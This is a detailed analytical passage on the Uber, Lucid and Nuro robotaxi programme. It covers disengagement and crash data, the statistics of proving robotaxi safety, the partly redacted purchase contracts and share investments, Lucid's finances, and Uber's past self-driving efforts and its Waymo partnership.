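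The CPUC also collects data from its permit holders. Nuro is first listed among the companies reporting as pilots for April to June 2026. This listing doesn't prove that Nuro carried anyone under the permit, because a company with no trips can submit a signed statement instead of a full report. A company with more than 300 trips in a quarter also has to report each time a car stopped when it should have been moving. These reports could eventually provide good public evidence about the stuck-car problem.

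Only Waymo reported under the deployment programme for that quarter. There is no fixed waiting time between the pilot and deployment programmes, and a company can stay in the pilot programme for years. Zoox filed its first pilot report for December 2018 and was still reporting as a pilot participant in mid-2026, though its vehicle has no steering wheel and the company also had to deal with federal rules.

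### Nuro's disengagements

For more than a decade, companies have had to report their test miles and disengagements to the DMV every year. A disengagement is when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* used the latest reports to argue that Nuro isn't ready. Consumer Watchdog is a campaign group that was also fighting an Uber ballot measure on injury lawsuits, but its figures come from the DMV.

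| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro's numbers in the table, which look bad, come from earlier versions of its system on other vehicles. They don't cover the Gravity's autonomous tests because the reporting year ended on November 30, 2025, and Nuro's software started driving the Gravity in December.

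Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, so one might count every time an operator touches the brake, while another might leave out cases where it judges the car would have coped. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

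In the table, Zoox went three times as far as Waymo between disengagements, but that does not mean its cars are three times as safe. Waymo's figures leave out the driving it does under its deployment permit, including its paid rides in California. The remaining test miles may include some of its hardest driving, such as tests of new software or driving on unfamiliar streets.

Consumer Watchdog also exaggerates when it writes that Nuro was "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". The 646 miles is an average, not a maximum. If takeovers happened at random at that average rate, about a third of 700-mile stretches would have none.

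Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025. At its 2024 rate it would have had about 77, and the difference is far too large to be luck. Nuro may have moved to harder streets, tried new software or told operators to take over sooner as it prepared to carry people, and none of these would mean that the system had become more dangerous. But the software may also have got worse at something. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and it would be fair to ask Nuro.

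The DMV is replacing disengagements with measures that depend less on an operator's judgement, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. In the version the DMV outlined in February 2026, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

This measure wouldn't count a sudden stop on a 25 mph street outside a school, although passengers might feel it as strongly as one that does count. A company could also improve its score by making its cars brake less, which is good only if the braking was unnecessary.

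### Nuro's crashes

Neither Consumer Watchdog nor the DMV's annual announcement gives a crash total for Nuro, and the November articles by Kothari, Maxwell and GeekRadar give no mileage or crash figures for the Gravity. Nuro's main public safety figure is therefore still its own claim of more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident.

The DMV posts the collision reports that companies file during testing, and its new rules expand those reports. Even crashes that weren't Nuro's fault can be informative. If other drivers keep rear-ending the Gravity, for example, it may be braking unexpectedly.

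A crash count is also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Five minor collisions would be an excellent record over 5 million miles but alarming over 50,000.

### Why 250 million miles

People worry most about deaths, but a robotaxi's death rate is extremely hard to measure. In recent years, about 1.2 people have died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that a robotaxi does better, its developer needs to drive it so far that, at the human rate, someone would almost certainly have died.

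The calculation is short. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%, which means *rn* must be about 3. Dividing 3 by 1.2 per 100 million gives 250 million miles. (This treats each fatal crash as one death, though a few kill more than one person.)

If a fleet drives 250 million miles with no fatal crash, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average would drive that far without a death only one time in 20. One fatal crash would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 395 million miles, even if the robotaxi wasn't to blame.

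The table shows how long 250 million miles would take if each car drove 240 miles a day.

| Number of cars | Miles a day | Time to reach 250 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24,000 | 28.5 years |
| 1,000 | 240,000 | 2.9 years |
| 35,000 | 8.4 million | 30 days |

The Gravity's test fleet is close in size to the one in the first row, so nobody can show before the launch that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. Uber's full order of at least 35,000 cars could provide the evidence in a month, but by then the public would have been riding in them for years. According to a RAND Corporation report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions. Miles alone therefore can't settle the question before launch for any company seeking a permit, and the lack of proof doesn't mean that the Gravity is dangerous.

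Injuries are easier to measure than deaths because they are more common. About 60 people are injured on American roads for each one killed, so a similar test for injuries would take about 4 million miles. A hundred cars could drive that in six months. But a car could avoid nearly all minor rear-end crashes and still be bad at noticing a pedestrian on a dark 45 mph road, where a mistake is much more likely to be fatal.

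The software also changes as the miles add up. If Nuro installs a major update after 3 million miles, those miles were driven with a somewhat different system. This is another reason a safety case needs more than a mileage total. Developers can also rerun old situations in simulation to check that an update hasn't broken anything.

### Waymo's record

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company with enough driverless miles to compare its safety record with that of human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million of its own driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

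Luck can't explain such a large difference over so many miles. The main uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable. Waymo mostly drives in cities, so comparing it with people on empty rural highways would be unfair, and people don't report every minor injury to the police. An older NBC Bay Area report, from when Waymo had completed about 5 million rides, described how companies struggled to find a fair comparison because people drive so many more miles. Waymo's additional miles have made the comparison much stronger since then, but the exact percentage still depends on the choice of human benchmark.

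Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few for a low death count alone to prove much about safety. Human drivers average 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than average would have one death or none about one time in six.

Waymo has shown that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can carry passengers on a large scale and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. This makes it more believable that Nuro could do the same, but Nuro still has to show it with its own cars, which use different software and sensors and a different remote team. Waymo has also had years of driverless service in which to find and fix mistakes.

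California's freeway ban on Waymo isn't direct evidence about the Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi either. The state imposed it on November 11, 2026, after several Waymo cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

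The Gravity's 45 mph limit rules out normal freeway driving in its driverless tests, and there is no reason to expect Nuro's software to make exactly the same mistake. But city streets also have construction closures and police officers directing traffic, so Nuro needs good evidence of how its software handles both.

The episode also shows that injury statistics leave out mistakes that hurt no one, such as driving into a closed road when nobody is there. Under its April rules, the DMV can restrict a company's locations, speeds, weather conditions or fleet size when public safety requires it, even if no one has been injured.

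### Why the launch moved to 2027

The companies haven't publicly explained the delay. GeekRadar and Kothari both report the new date, the first quarter of 2027, without a reason.

The driverless testing permit probably wasn't what caused the delay, because Nuro had it by May at the latest and the companies didn't announce driverless tests until late November, six months later. Kothari reports that the cars in those tests have upgraded hardware and software, so Nuro may have been waiting for the newer equipment. It may also have needed more time to finish its safety case or to fix problems found in testing. Any of these would be an ordinary reason for a delay, and there isn't enough public evidence to choose between them.

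By November 24, a paid driverless launch in 2026 was almost impossible anyway, because the companies had only 37 days left to complete the driverless miles, get a deployment permit from the DMV and then get the CPUC's approval to charge for rides.

The new date gives them until March 31, about 18 weeks after the announcement. The miles should be easy to complete, but neither agency has promised a decision by then. Nuro could open a small free service sooner under a Driverless Pilot permit, if the CPUC grants one. But Kothari writes that the public can expect paid rides in the first quarter, and Nuro can't offer those without a deployment permit from each agency.

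## The contracts between the three companies

If the launch slips again, the three companies would lose different amounts, depending largely on contracts that are only partly public. The most detailed is the production agreement that Uber and Lucid signed on July 16, 2025. It required Lucid to have a separate integration agreement with Nuro, covering the self-driving hardware and its installation, by the same day. Uber's terms with Nuro aren't public.

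Lucid had to file the production agreement because it is a listed company and the contract is important to its business. It could redact terms it considered both confidential and not material to investors, and it redacted many.

### Uber's promise to buy Gravitys

Under the agreement in Lucid's filing, Uber and its fleet operators must buy at least 20,000 Gravity Plus cars within six years of the start of production, a commitment called the minimum quantity guarantee. Uber has to buy the first 10,000 by an earlier deadline, which the companies redacted, and the rest by the end of the six years.

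This is firmer than the press release of July 17, 2025, in which Uber only "aims to deploy" 20,000 or more cars. But Uber's promise depends on Lucid continuing to make the ordinary Gravity, meeting quality thresholds, delivering orders on time and building as many cars as the agreed forecasts call for.

If the forecast for a year were 3,000 cars and Lucid could build only 2,000, Uber might argue that it was no longer committed to the full 20,000. Outsiders can't tell whether that argument would succeed, because the companies redacted the entire exhibit on ordering and delivery, including the rules for binding forecasts.

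In *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*, Dent (2026) treats the CEO's admission as part of Lucid's excuse for a weak third quarter. Delivering robotaxis to a few depots should be easier than tracking cars for thousands of private buyers, but Lucid can't fill a large order on time if it loses track of its stock.

Lucid may also stop making the robotaxi if it stops making the ordinary Gravity, but if Uber asks, it must first negotiate in good faith to extend production. If Lucid can't extend production, and Uber hasn't bought its minimum and doesn't expect to in time, the guarantee becomes void when production ends. Lucid could therefore lose the robotaxi order if the ordinary Gravity sells poorly.

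### Exclusivity, termination and disputes

The table sets out the main terms of the Lucid agreement.

| Subject | Public terms | Redacted terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 20,000 cars in six years | Deadline for the first 10,000; two grounds on which Uber may reduce the total |
| Exclusivity | A restriction on Lucid after production starts | What Lucid may not do, and for how long |
| Price | A formula sets it | The formula |
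| Warranty | Lucid's standard warranty | A two-page addendum that changes it |
| Recalls | Lucid decides, and pays for repairs | Part of the definition of a recall |
| Termination | For an uncorrected serious breach, or bankruptcy | Notice periods; length of the agreement |
| Liability | Each company covers some claims | Most exceptions; the limit on damages |

The two grounds for reducing the total are the most important omission. Either could be narrow, such as a change in the law, or broad enough to cover a long delay in Nuro's software. Lucid's shareholders would probably consider that material.

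The exclusivity clause is even less informative, since the companies blanked out almost everything except "Lucid shall not". It probably limits Lucid's ability to supply similar robotaxis to Uber's rivals. Lucid has still made its deal with Bolt, so either the restriction doesn't cover those cars or Uber has allowed an exception.

Either company can terminate the agreement if the other goes bankrupt, stops doing business, or commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it in time. No public clause lets a company leave because it has changed its mind. If the agreement ends, the guarantee ends with it, but the provisions on warranties and injury claims continue.

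Disputes go first to a committee with two members from each company, then to senior executives, and finally to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. The arbitrator can award only money, so if Uber stopped buying at 6,000 cars, Lucid could seek compensation, but the arbitrator couldn't order Uber to buy the rest. The agreement appears to cap most damages at an amount the companies redacted. Because the arbitration would be confidential, the public might learn of such a dispute only if the law required Uber or Lucid to disclose it.

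### Warranty and recalls

Lucid's standard warranty excludes cars used as taxis, and Lucid may cancel the whole warranty of a car that carries paying passengers. That would make the warranty nearly useless for a robotaxi, so the redacted addendum presumably removes this exclusion.

The standard warranty covers most parts for four years or 50,000 miles, and the motors and main battery for eight years or 100,000 miles, whichever comes first. A robotaxi driving 240 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in about seven months and 100,000 in about 14. If the addendum kept those limits, the owner would be paying for most repairs within the car's first year. Even on a private car, the standard warranty doesn't cover tires, brake pads or worn seats.

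Under the public terms, Uber and Lucid must report possible safety defects to each other, but only Lucid decides whether to recall the cars, and it pays for the repairs. If a loose connector kept 5,000 robotaxis off the road for two days each, Lucid would pay for the parts and labour, but the fleet would lose 10,000 car-days of fares. The public text doesn't establish whether Uber or a fleet operator could recover that money.

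Lucid accepts no liability for defects in Nuro's software updates. Lucid's integration agreement must require Nuro to carry insurance, compensate Lucid for certain claims and promptly fix faults that the software causes.

If someone is hurt, Lucid defends Uber against some claims and Uber defends Lucid against others, but most of the terms that divide the claims between them are redacted. When the evidence doesn't clearly show which company should defend a claim, they treat it as a joint claim and cooperate on the defence. A claim over a late stop at a crosswalk could easily be joint, since the cause might be the brakes, the software or the connection between them.

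### How 20,000 and 25,000 make 35,000

In March 2026, AAP reported Lucid's announcement that it was finalising a second deal with Uber, similar in scale to the Gravity deal, for robotaxis based on Lucid's planned midsize model. The companies signed it on April 14. Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the minimum as 25,000 Midsize Plus cars over six years from the start of production, which is targeted for late 2028. Nuro will again supply the driving software.

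The conditions closely follow those in the first agreement. Lucid has to keep making the ordinary midsize car, meet quality thresholds and deliver on time. For purchases outside the United States, the guarantee also depends on Lucid's ability to get and keep the necessary permits.

The two minimums add up to 45,000 cars, but the first agreement lets Uber meet up to 10,000 of its original commitment by buying other vehicles under a later deal. The description of those vehicles is redacted, but Lucid confirmed in its April filing that the midsize cars count.

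| Commitment | Cars |
|---|---|
| Gravitys in the July 2025 agreement | 20,000 |
| Midsize cars in the April 2026 agreement | +25,000 |
| Midsize cars that also count towards the first agreement | −10,000 |
| Combined minimum | 35,000 |

The April deal therefore added 15,000 cars to Uber's commitment but cut the minimum number of Gravitys to about 10,000, half the original number. Uber can still buy more Gravitys if it wants. The total of 35,000 cars includes both models, according to Lucid (2026), although some press reports describe them all as Gravitys. Stocktwits' *Lucid Gets A Triple Boost* correctly calculates that the total commitment rose by 75%, but that percentage doesn't reflect the smaller guarantee for the Gravity, the only model the companies are testing.

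The 35,000 cars are also spread over more than the six years often given in news reports, because each agreement has its own six-year period. If production starts on schedule, the first period runs from late 2026 to late 2032 and the second from late 2028 to late 2034, so Uber has about eight years in all.

It's less clear what happens if Lucid never builds the midsize robotaxi. The public wording subtracts midsize vehicles "purchased" from the guarantee, which suggests that they count only once Uber buys them. But it also says the companies will amend the agreement to reduce the guarantee, and they redacted the details. Lucid could argue that the guarantee still covers the second 10,000 Gravitys, while Uber could argue that the reduction has already taken effect.

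The midsize car is already late. In November 2025, Electrek reported that Lucid planned to start producing the ordinary version in late 2026. A year later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) put the planned launch in the second half of 2027. The robotaxi's target is still about a year after that, but further delays to the ordinary car would use up that margin.

### Uber's shares in Lucid

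Uber agreed to buy $300 million of Lucid shares in July 2025 and another $200 million in April 2026. The shares were newly issued, so the money went to Lucid rather than to existing shareholders. These investments aren't a deposit on the cars and don't reduce the number of cars Uber has to buy.

For its first purchase, Uber paid the average share price over the 30 trading days before the companies signed the production agreement. According to Lucid's filing, each day's average was weighted by volume, so prices at which more shares changed hands counted for more. If 900 shares traded at $2 and 100 at $3, the weighted average would be $2.10, while a simple average of the two prices would be $2.50. Averaging over 30 days reduced the effect of any sudden jump, and ending the period before the announcement meant that Uber didn't pay extra because of a price rise caused by its own order.

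The result was a price of $2.1874 a share, which gave Uber 137,151,217 shares. Lucid has since carried out a reverse split, exchanging every ten old shares for one new one without changing the value of anyone's holding. The 2025 price is equivalent to $21.87 per new share.

In April 2026, Uber bought 24,038,462 Lucid shares for $200 million, or $8.32 each, according to the purchase agreement (Lucid, 2026). Adjusted for the reverse split, Uber paid 62% less per share than it had nine months earlier, though the unadjusted price had nearly quadrupled.

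The shares have fallen further. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists a price of $4.16 dated 10/6/26, presumably October 6. The table's last column uses that price.

| Purchase | Amount paid | Shares, adjusted for the split | Price per share | Value at $4.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $300 million | 13.7 million | $21.87 | $57 million |
| April 2026 | $200 million | 24.0 million | $8.32 | $100 million |
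| Total | $500 million | 37.8 million | $13.24 | $157 million |

On paper, Uber had lost about $343 million, or 69% of its investment. That is almost $10,000 for each of the 35,000 cars, though Uber may recover some or all of it if the shares rise.

Uber agreed to hold each block of shares for 18 months after that purchase closed, so it couldn't sell when the price began to fall. The rule for the 2025 shares also bans short sales and similar trades that would protect Uber against a fall in the price without its having to sell. If the first purchase closed in the third quarter of 2025 as planned, Uber can sell those shares from the first quarter of 2027, the quarter in which the robotaxi is due to launch. It has to keep the second block until about October 2027.

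Lucid said it would use the $300 million for engineering and other one-off costs of the Gravity Plus, and for general corporate purposes. It intends to spend the $200 million on designing and developing the midsize robotaxi. Uber is therefore helping to pay to develop cars it has promised to buy, and receives shares in return.

The shares also make Uber one of Lucid's largest owners. Lucid had about 330 million ordinary shares four days before the April deal. With the new shares included, Uber owns nearly 11%, although a separate $300 million share offering that Lucid announced that week would have reduced the percentage somewhat.

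### Uber's investment in Nuro

Much less is public about Uber's stake in Nuro, which isn't listed on a stock exchange. The July 2025 release says only that Uber planned "multi-hundred-million dollar investments in both Nuro and Lucid". It gives no separate amount for Nuro and mentions no milestones Nuro must reach to receive the money.

The contracts may still include milestones. In April 2026, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that strong execution by both companies kept Uber "on track to deepen our investment", Stocktwits reported. His remark suggests that progress affects how much Uber invests, but it doesn't show that the contracts set targets. Milestones would help Uber limit its losses if the software fell behind, but they could also leave Nuro short of money when it needed more engineers to catch up.

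### Lucid's finances

Lucid is the most obvious financial risk of the three companies. In the first quarter of 2026, it estimated an operating loss of about $1 billion on revenue of about $282 million. By the third quarter, revenue had risen to $350 million, and Lucid (2026) reported that it had cut its cash use by 30% from the previous quarter. It still used $1.04 billion in the third quarter, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

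Most of the rescue money comes from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF). A PIF affiliate, Lucid's majority shareholder, provides a loan that Lucid can draw in stages. In April 2026 the loan's total size rose to about $2.5 billion, and the lender dropped a requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of cash and available credit. In November, PIF agreed to add another $1.75 billion.

After the November increase, Lucid had $3.75 billion in liquidity, counting cash and credit it could still draw. A year earlier, after a similar increase, Lucid (2025) put the figure at about $5.5 billion.

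Lucid expects the $3.75 billion to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At the third quarter's rate of spending, it would run out around the end of August. Lucid must spend less than about $940 million a quarter on average to reach October. That seems achievable, since Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Lucid has already saved $800 million of a planned $1.4 billion, but starting production of a new midsize car is expensive. Even if Lucid meets its forecast, the money will run out about a year before the midsize robotaxi is due.

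Uber's order won't close that gap soon. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per Gravity Plus, 10,000 cars would bring Lucid $1 billion over several years. That is slightly less than the cash Lucid used in the third quarter alone, and Lucid would have to spend much of the revenue building the cars.

### If the software is late

Lucid isn't responsible for the driving software or for the permits to use it. The publicly disclosed conditions on the guarantee don't include working software, so Uber might have to buy cars that can't yet carry passengers without a driver.

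The deadlines make this worse for Uber because they run from the start of production rather than the launch of the service. Suppose the redacted deadline for the first 10,000 cars is three years after production starts. If Uber bought none in the first year because the software wasn't ready, it would have to buy 5,000 a year for the next two years, instead of about 3,300 a year for three.

If the service launched late, Uber would probably try to order fewer cars at first, and the redacted forecasting rules may allow this. Lucid would then have tools and workers prepared for higher production. Nuro would have to keep paying its engineers while it waited for income from the service. The public terms don't require Nuro to compensate Uber for a late launch, though the unpublished contract between them might.

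A shorter delay could cost Uber very little. If Lucid starts slowly and the service opens in early 2027, few robotaxis will sit unused until the software is ready.

### If demand is weak

The guarantee puts most of this risk on Uber. If rider demand supports only 6,000 Gravitys, Uber and its fleet operators still have to buy 10,000, unless Lucid has failed to meet its conditions or one of the two redacted exceptions applies.

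Uber might buy the other 4,000 and resell them. They have steering wheels and pedals, so they could be useful as ordinary cars. If Uber lost $40,000 on each, another invented figure, it would lose $160 million. It could instead refuse to buy them and face a claim for damages, or offer Lucid a smaller payment to end the commitment.

Fleet operators can take some of the risk from Uber by buying cars themselves. A fleet operator that owns 500 robotaxis has to make its loan payments even when half the cars are parked. But Uber is still bound by its guarantee to Lucid, so it has to make up the shortfall if fleet operators buy too few cars.

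Lucid isn't fully protected either, because Uber can stop buying once it has met its minimum, which could leave Lucid with more capacity than it needs.

### If Lucid runs out of money

In a bankruptcy, Uber would probably lose most or all of its investment in Lucid, because ordinary shareholders are paid last. PIF's affiliate ranks ahead of Uber both as a major lender and as the holder of $550 million of preferred shares, which it bought in April. Those shares earn 9% a year in additional value instead of cash, so their claim, which comes before Uber's, would grow to about $718 million after three years.

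However, PIF has much more money at risk than Uber, which gives it a strong reason to keep Lucid in business. It has done so repeatedly, but it has no public obligation to add more money after the current loan.

Uber could terminate the production agreement if Lucid went bankrupt, which would free it from the guarantee. It would still own the Gravitys it had already bought, and their warranty would be worth little if Lucid couldn't pay for repairs. Fleet operators would also need brake parts, replacement sensors and software fixes for the car itself. Another company might buy Lucid's business and continue to supply these, perhaps at higher prices.

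Nuro would lose the vehicle it has spent more than a year preparing. It could adapt its software to another car, but would have to redo much of the integration, testing and safety case.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The optimistic view is that the guarantee gives a small carmaker a large customer that can afford to pay. Under the contract, Uber can reduce the guaranteed number only in limited circumstances. Uber also had nine months to watch Lucid and Nuro at work before it increased its commitment. When it did, Khosrowshahi said both companies were "executing extremely well against our fast-moving shared roadmap".

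He said that when the companies still planned to launch in 2026, and he had an interest in sounding confident because Uber was buying another $200 million of Lucid shares. Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Hires New CEO as PIF, Uber Commit Another $750 Million* (2026) described the same day's news less optimistically, as an effort to shore up Lucid's operations at a "crucial juncture". Silvio Napoli, who had run the elevator maker Schindler, was to take over as Lucid's chief executive.

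On the skeptical reading, Lucid can rely on the guarantee only if it delivers on time, maintains quality and keeps selling enough ordinary Gravitys to justify making them. None of that looks certain after a year of supply delays, quality problems and unsold cars.

The doubtful reading is more persuasive for now, because Uber's ability to pay was never the main weakness and the guarantee doesn't give Lucid money in advance to fix its problems. But if Lucid delivers good cars on time, Uber will have to buy thousands of them or pay damages, even if the robotaxi business is less profitable than Uber hoped.

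## Uber's move from listing Waymo's cars to buying its own

Uber built its business on cars that its drivers buy, fuel and clean themselves. When demand drops, the drivers go home and cost Uber nothing. But a Gravity that Uber owns will lose value every day, whether or not it carries passengers. Uber took on this expense after trying two other ways of getting robotaxis.

### Three ways to offer a robotaxi ride

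Uber developed its own driving system until 2020 and now lists Waymo's robotaxis in its app. For the Gravity, it plans to buy the cars and pay to license the software that drives them.

| | Developing the system | Listing Waymo's cars (Austin and Atlanta) | Buying Gravitys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare the rider pays | Uber | Uber, apparently | Uber, presumably |
| Dispatch | Uber | Uber | Uber |
| Cleaning and repair | Uber | Uber | Uber or a fleet operator |
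| Booking data | Uber | Uber; Waymo's access isn't public | Uber; Nuro's access isn't public |
| Driving software | Uber | Waymo | Nuro |
| Owner of the car | Uber | Waymo | Uber or a fleet operator |

The middle column comes mostly from the 2024 announcement of the Austin and Atlanta service, in which Uber and Waymo divided the work. Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars and run the depots. Waymo would operate the driving system and handle roadside assistance and some rider support. The companies didn't say who would set fares or hold customer data. But a rider in those cities requests an ordinary UberX or Uber Comfort and may get a Waymo, so Uber has to quote a price before anyone knows which kind of car will come. Uber also needs the rider's name, pickup point and destination.

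Listing doesn't always involve this much work for Uber. A robotaxi company could clean and repair its own cars and use Uber only to find passengers.

Uber's financial risk also depends on its payment terms with the car's owner. As an invented example, suppose a listed robotaxi takes $400 in fares on a good day and $200 on a bad one. If Uber keeps a 20% commission, it earns $80 or $40. If it instead guarantees the owner $300 a day, it gains $100 on the good day and loses $100 on the bad one, so it takes on much of the risk of owning the car without owning it.

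### Uber's own driving system and the Tempe crash

Uber began developing a driving system in Pittsburgh in 2015. In December 2016, under chief executive Travis Kalanick, it put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the permits California required. Maxwell recalls that the DMV ordered them off the road about a week later. Uber continued testing in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its Volvos flipped over in a collision in March 2017.

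On the night of March 18, 2018, another of the Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. At that speed it would travel about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and emergency braking could have stopped it in about 32 metres.

The software didn't brake because it failed to predict the pedestrian's path. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed for the prediction. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

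The investigators blamed the safety operator's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of operators. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

As the developer, Uber was responsible for the software, the changes to the car and the person at the wheel. In the Gravity programme, Nuro is responsible for the software and Lucid for the car. This should help if both are better at their jobs than Uber was, but two companies now have to make the software and the car work together, and in the Volvo those systems failed to do so.

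Waymo had also sued Uber, accusing it of using trade secrets that Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive, had brought with him. Uber settled in February 2018 with shares worth about $245 million. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora for shares and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Uber has since returned to development in a small way. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi described AV Labs, a team deploying hundreds of cars with sensors to collect driving data for Uber's partners. He said it was not an attempt to rebuild the driving system. That is believable, since a robotaxi takes more than data from a few hundred cars, though the data would be a useful start if Uber ever changed its mind.

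### Waymo's cars on Uber's app

Uber and Waymo became partners five years after the lawsuit. In May 2023, Waymo (2023) announced a multi-year agreement to put "a set number" of its cars on Uber's app in Phoenix for rides and deliveries. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app* said the next agreement, in September 2024, deepened the bond between "once-bitter rivals". The Austin service opened on March 4, 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and the Atlanta service followed in June.

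| City | On Uber's app | On Waymo's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Late 2023 to May 2026 | Since 2020 |
| Austin | Since March 2025, to at least May 2028 | Planned for January 2028 |
| Atlanta | Since June 2025, to at least May 2028 | Planned for January 2028 |

Waymo said its Phoenix arrangement with Uber ended in May 2026, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*. Some reports date the end to late June, when the companies confirmed it, but riders had already noticed that the cars were gone. Deliveries had stopped a year before the arrangement ended. The programme was always small, reaching "just over a dozen vehicles", according to an Uber spokesperson quoted in Transport Topics' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*. Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, and Uber said it would bring another robotaxi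 company to the city but didn't name it.

Austin and Atlanta matter much more, because Waymo planned to put hundreds of cars there and offered them only through Uber. On July 24, 2026, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it plans to open its own app in both cities in January 2028. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, Uber expects the current fleet to stay on its app through at least May 2028, when the contract ends. Riders should therefore be able to book a Waymo through either app for about four months.

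The notice ends exclusivity but not the partnership, although some later headlines describe a complete break. The *Financial Times* reported that Waymo had discussed leaving altogether, but Waymo could still renew after May 2028 and use both apps, as it did in Phoenix. The exclusivity also appears to have restricted Uber, whose spokesperson said that its end would let Uber launch with other robotaxi companies in the two cities.

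Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg interview in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave the company's reasons. She said Waymo had used partners early on because it lacked scale, and that it was now important "to have that relationship with the rider". Waymo now has roughly 4,000 cars and a popular app, so it needs Uber less than it did in 2023.

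### What each company complained about

The companies haven't made most of their complaints public. The main account is a July 24 *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. The Reuters journalists Mandayam and Rooprai summarised the report but couldn't verify it.

Waymo reportedly complained about its cars' cleanliness and routing. Uber is responsible for cleaning the cars in Austin and Atlanta, so if they were dirty, Uber or its contractors were at fault. "Routing" could refer to where Uber sends empty cars or to the roads they take with a passenger.

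Mawakana complained about the service, calling it "a little bit of a crapshoot" because a rider who wants a Waymo can't be sure of getting one on Uber's app. This is partly deliberate on Uber's part, since sending the closest suitable car keeps waits short. But it may annoy someone who has used Waymo's app in San Francisco and likes travelling without a driver.

Uber reportedly objected that Waymo's cars suddenly became unavailable in bad weather. Many people want rides then, and Uber has to find human drivers at short notice. Uber can't fix this with better depots, because Waymo decides when its system can drive safely. Uber also said the partnership had "unsustainable financial terms". The terms are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether they were unfair or just worse than Uber had hoped.

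Uber has criticised Waymo's driving too. In April, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video of a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze in front of his car. One video is weak evidence about the safety of 4,000 cars, and Waymo's injury record is good.

The companies also disagree about regulation, according to the trade site Just Auto. Uber has complained that robotaxis serve wealthy neighbourhoods but not places like Oakland, where companies have permission to operate. Uber has a commercial interest in this argument, because a city that values wide coverage will also value a network with human drivers.

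Buying Gravitys would solve only some of these problems. Uber could clean the cars to its own standard and wouldn't have to share fares with a company that has its own app. But Nuro's cars also stop in heavy rain and fog, so the weather problem would remain.

### A software supplier can leave

Phoenix is the clearest example of why Uber might want to own cars. When Uber's arrangement with Waymo there ended, Waymo took back every robotaxi. Uber would have kept the cars if it had owned them.

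Nuro is also less likely to leave Uber the way Waymo did, because Waymo already had its own riders and Nuro has no taxi app. Uber owns shares in Nuro, too. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said Uber's investments in software partners typically come with "clear milestones" and put Uber at the front of the line when the technology is ready.

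A Gravity can't work as a robotaxi without driving software. If Nuro went bankrupt, sold itself to a competitor or raised its licence fee sharply, Uber would own a fleet of expensively equipped SUVs that it might not be able to run as robotaxis. Nuro also holds the California permits, and Uber couldn't simply pass them to a new supplier.

Replacing Nuro would take a long time. Nuro needed about 14 months to get from its first Gravity to driverless tests. A new supplier might be faster because Lucid would already know the car's controls, or slower if the supplier's software needed different sensors.

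Uber would lose rides if either Waymo or Nuro left. But if Nuro left after Uber had bought 5,000 Gravitys at an assumed $75,000 each, Uber would also have $375 million worth of idle cars. It could hire people to drive some of them, since they have steering wheels, but it would then be paying for both the car and the driver.

### Uber can keep the cars busy

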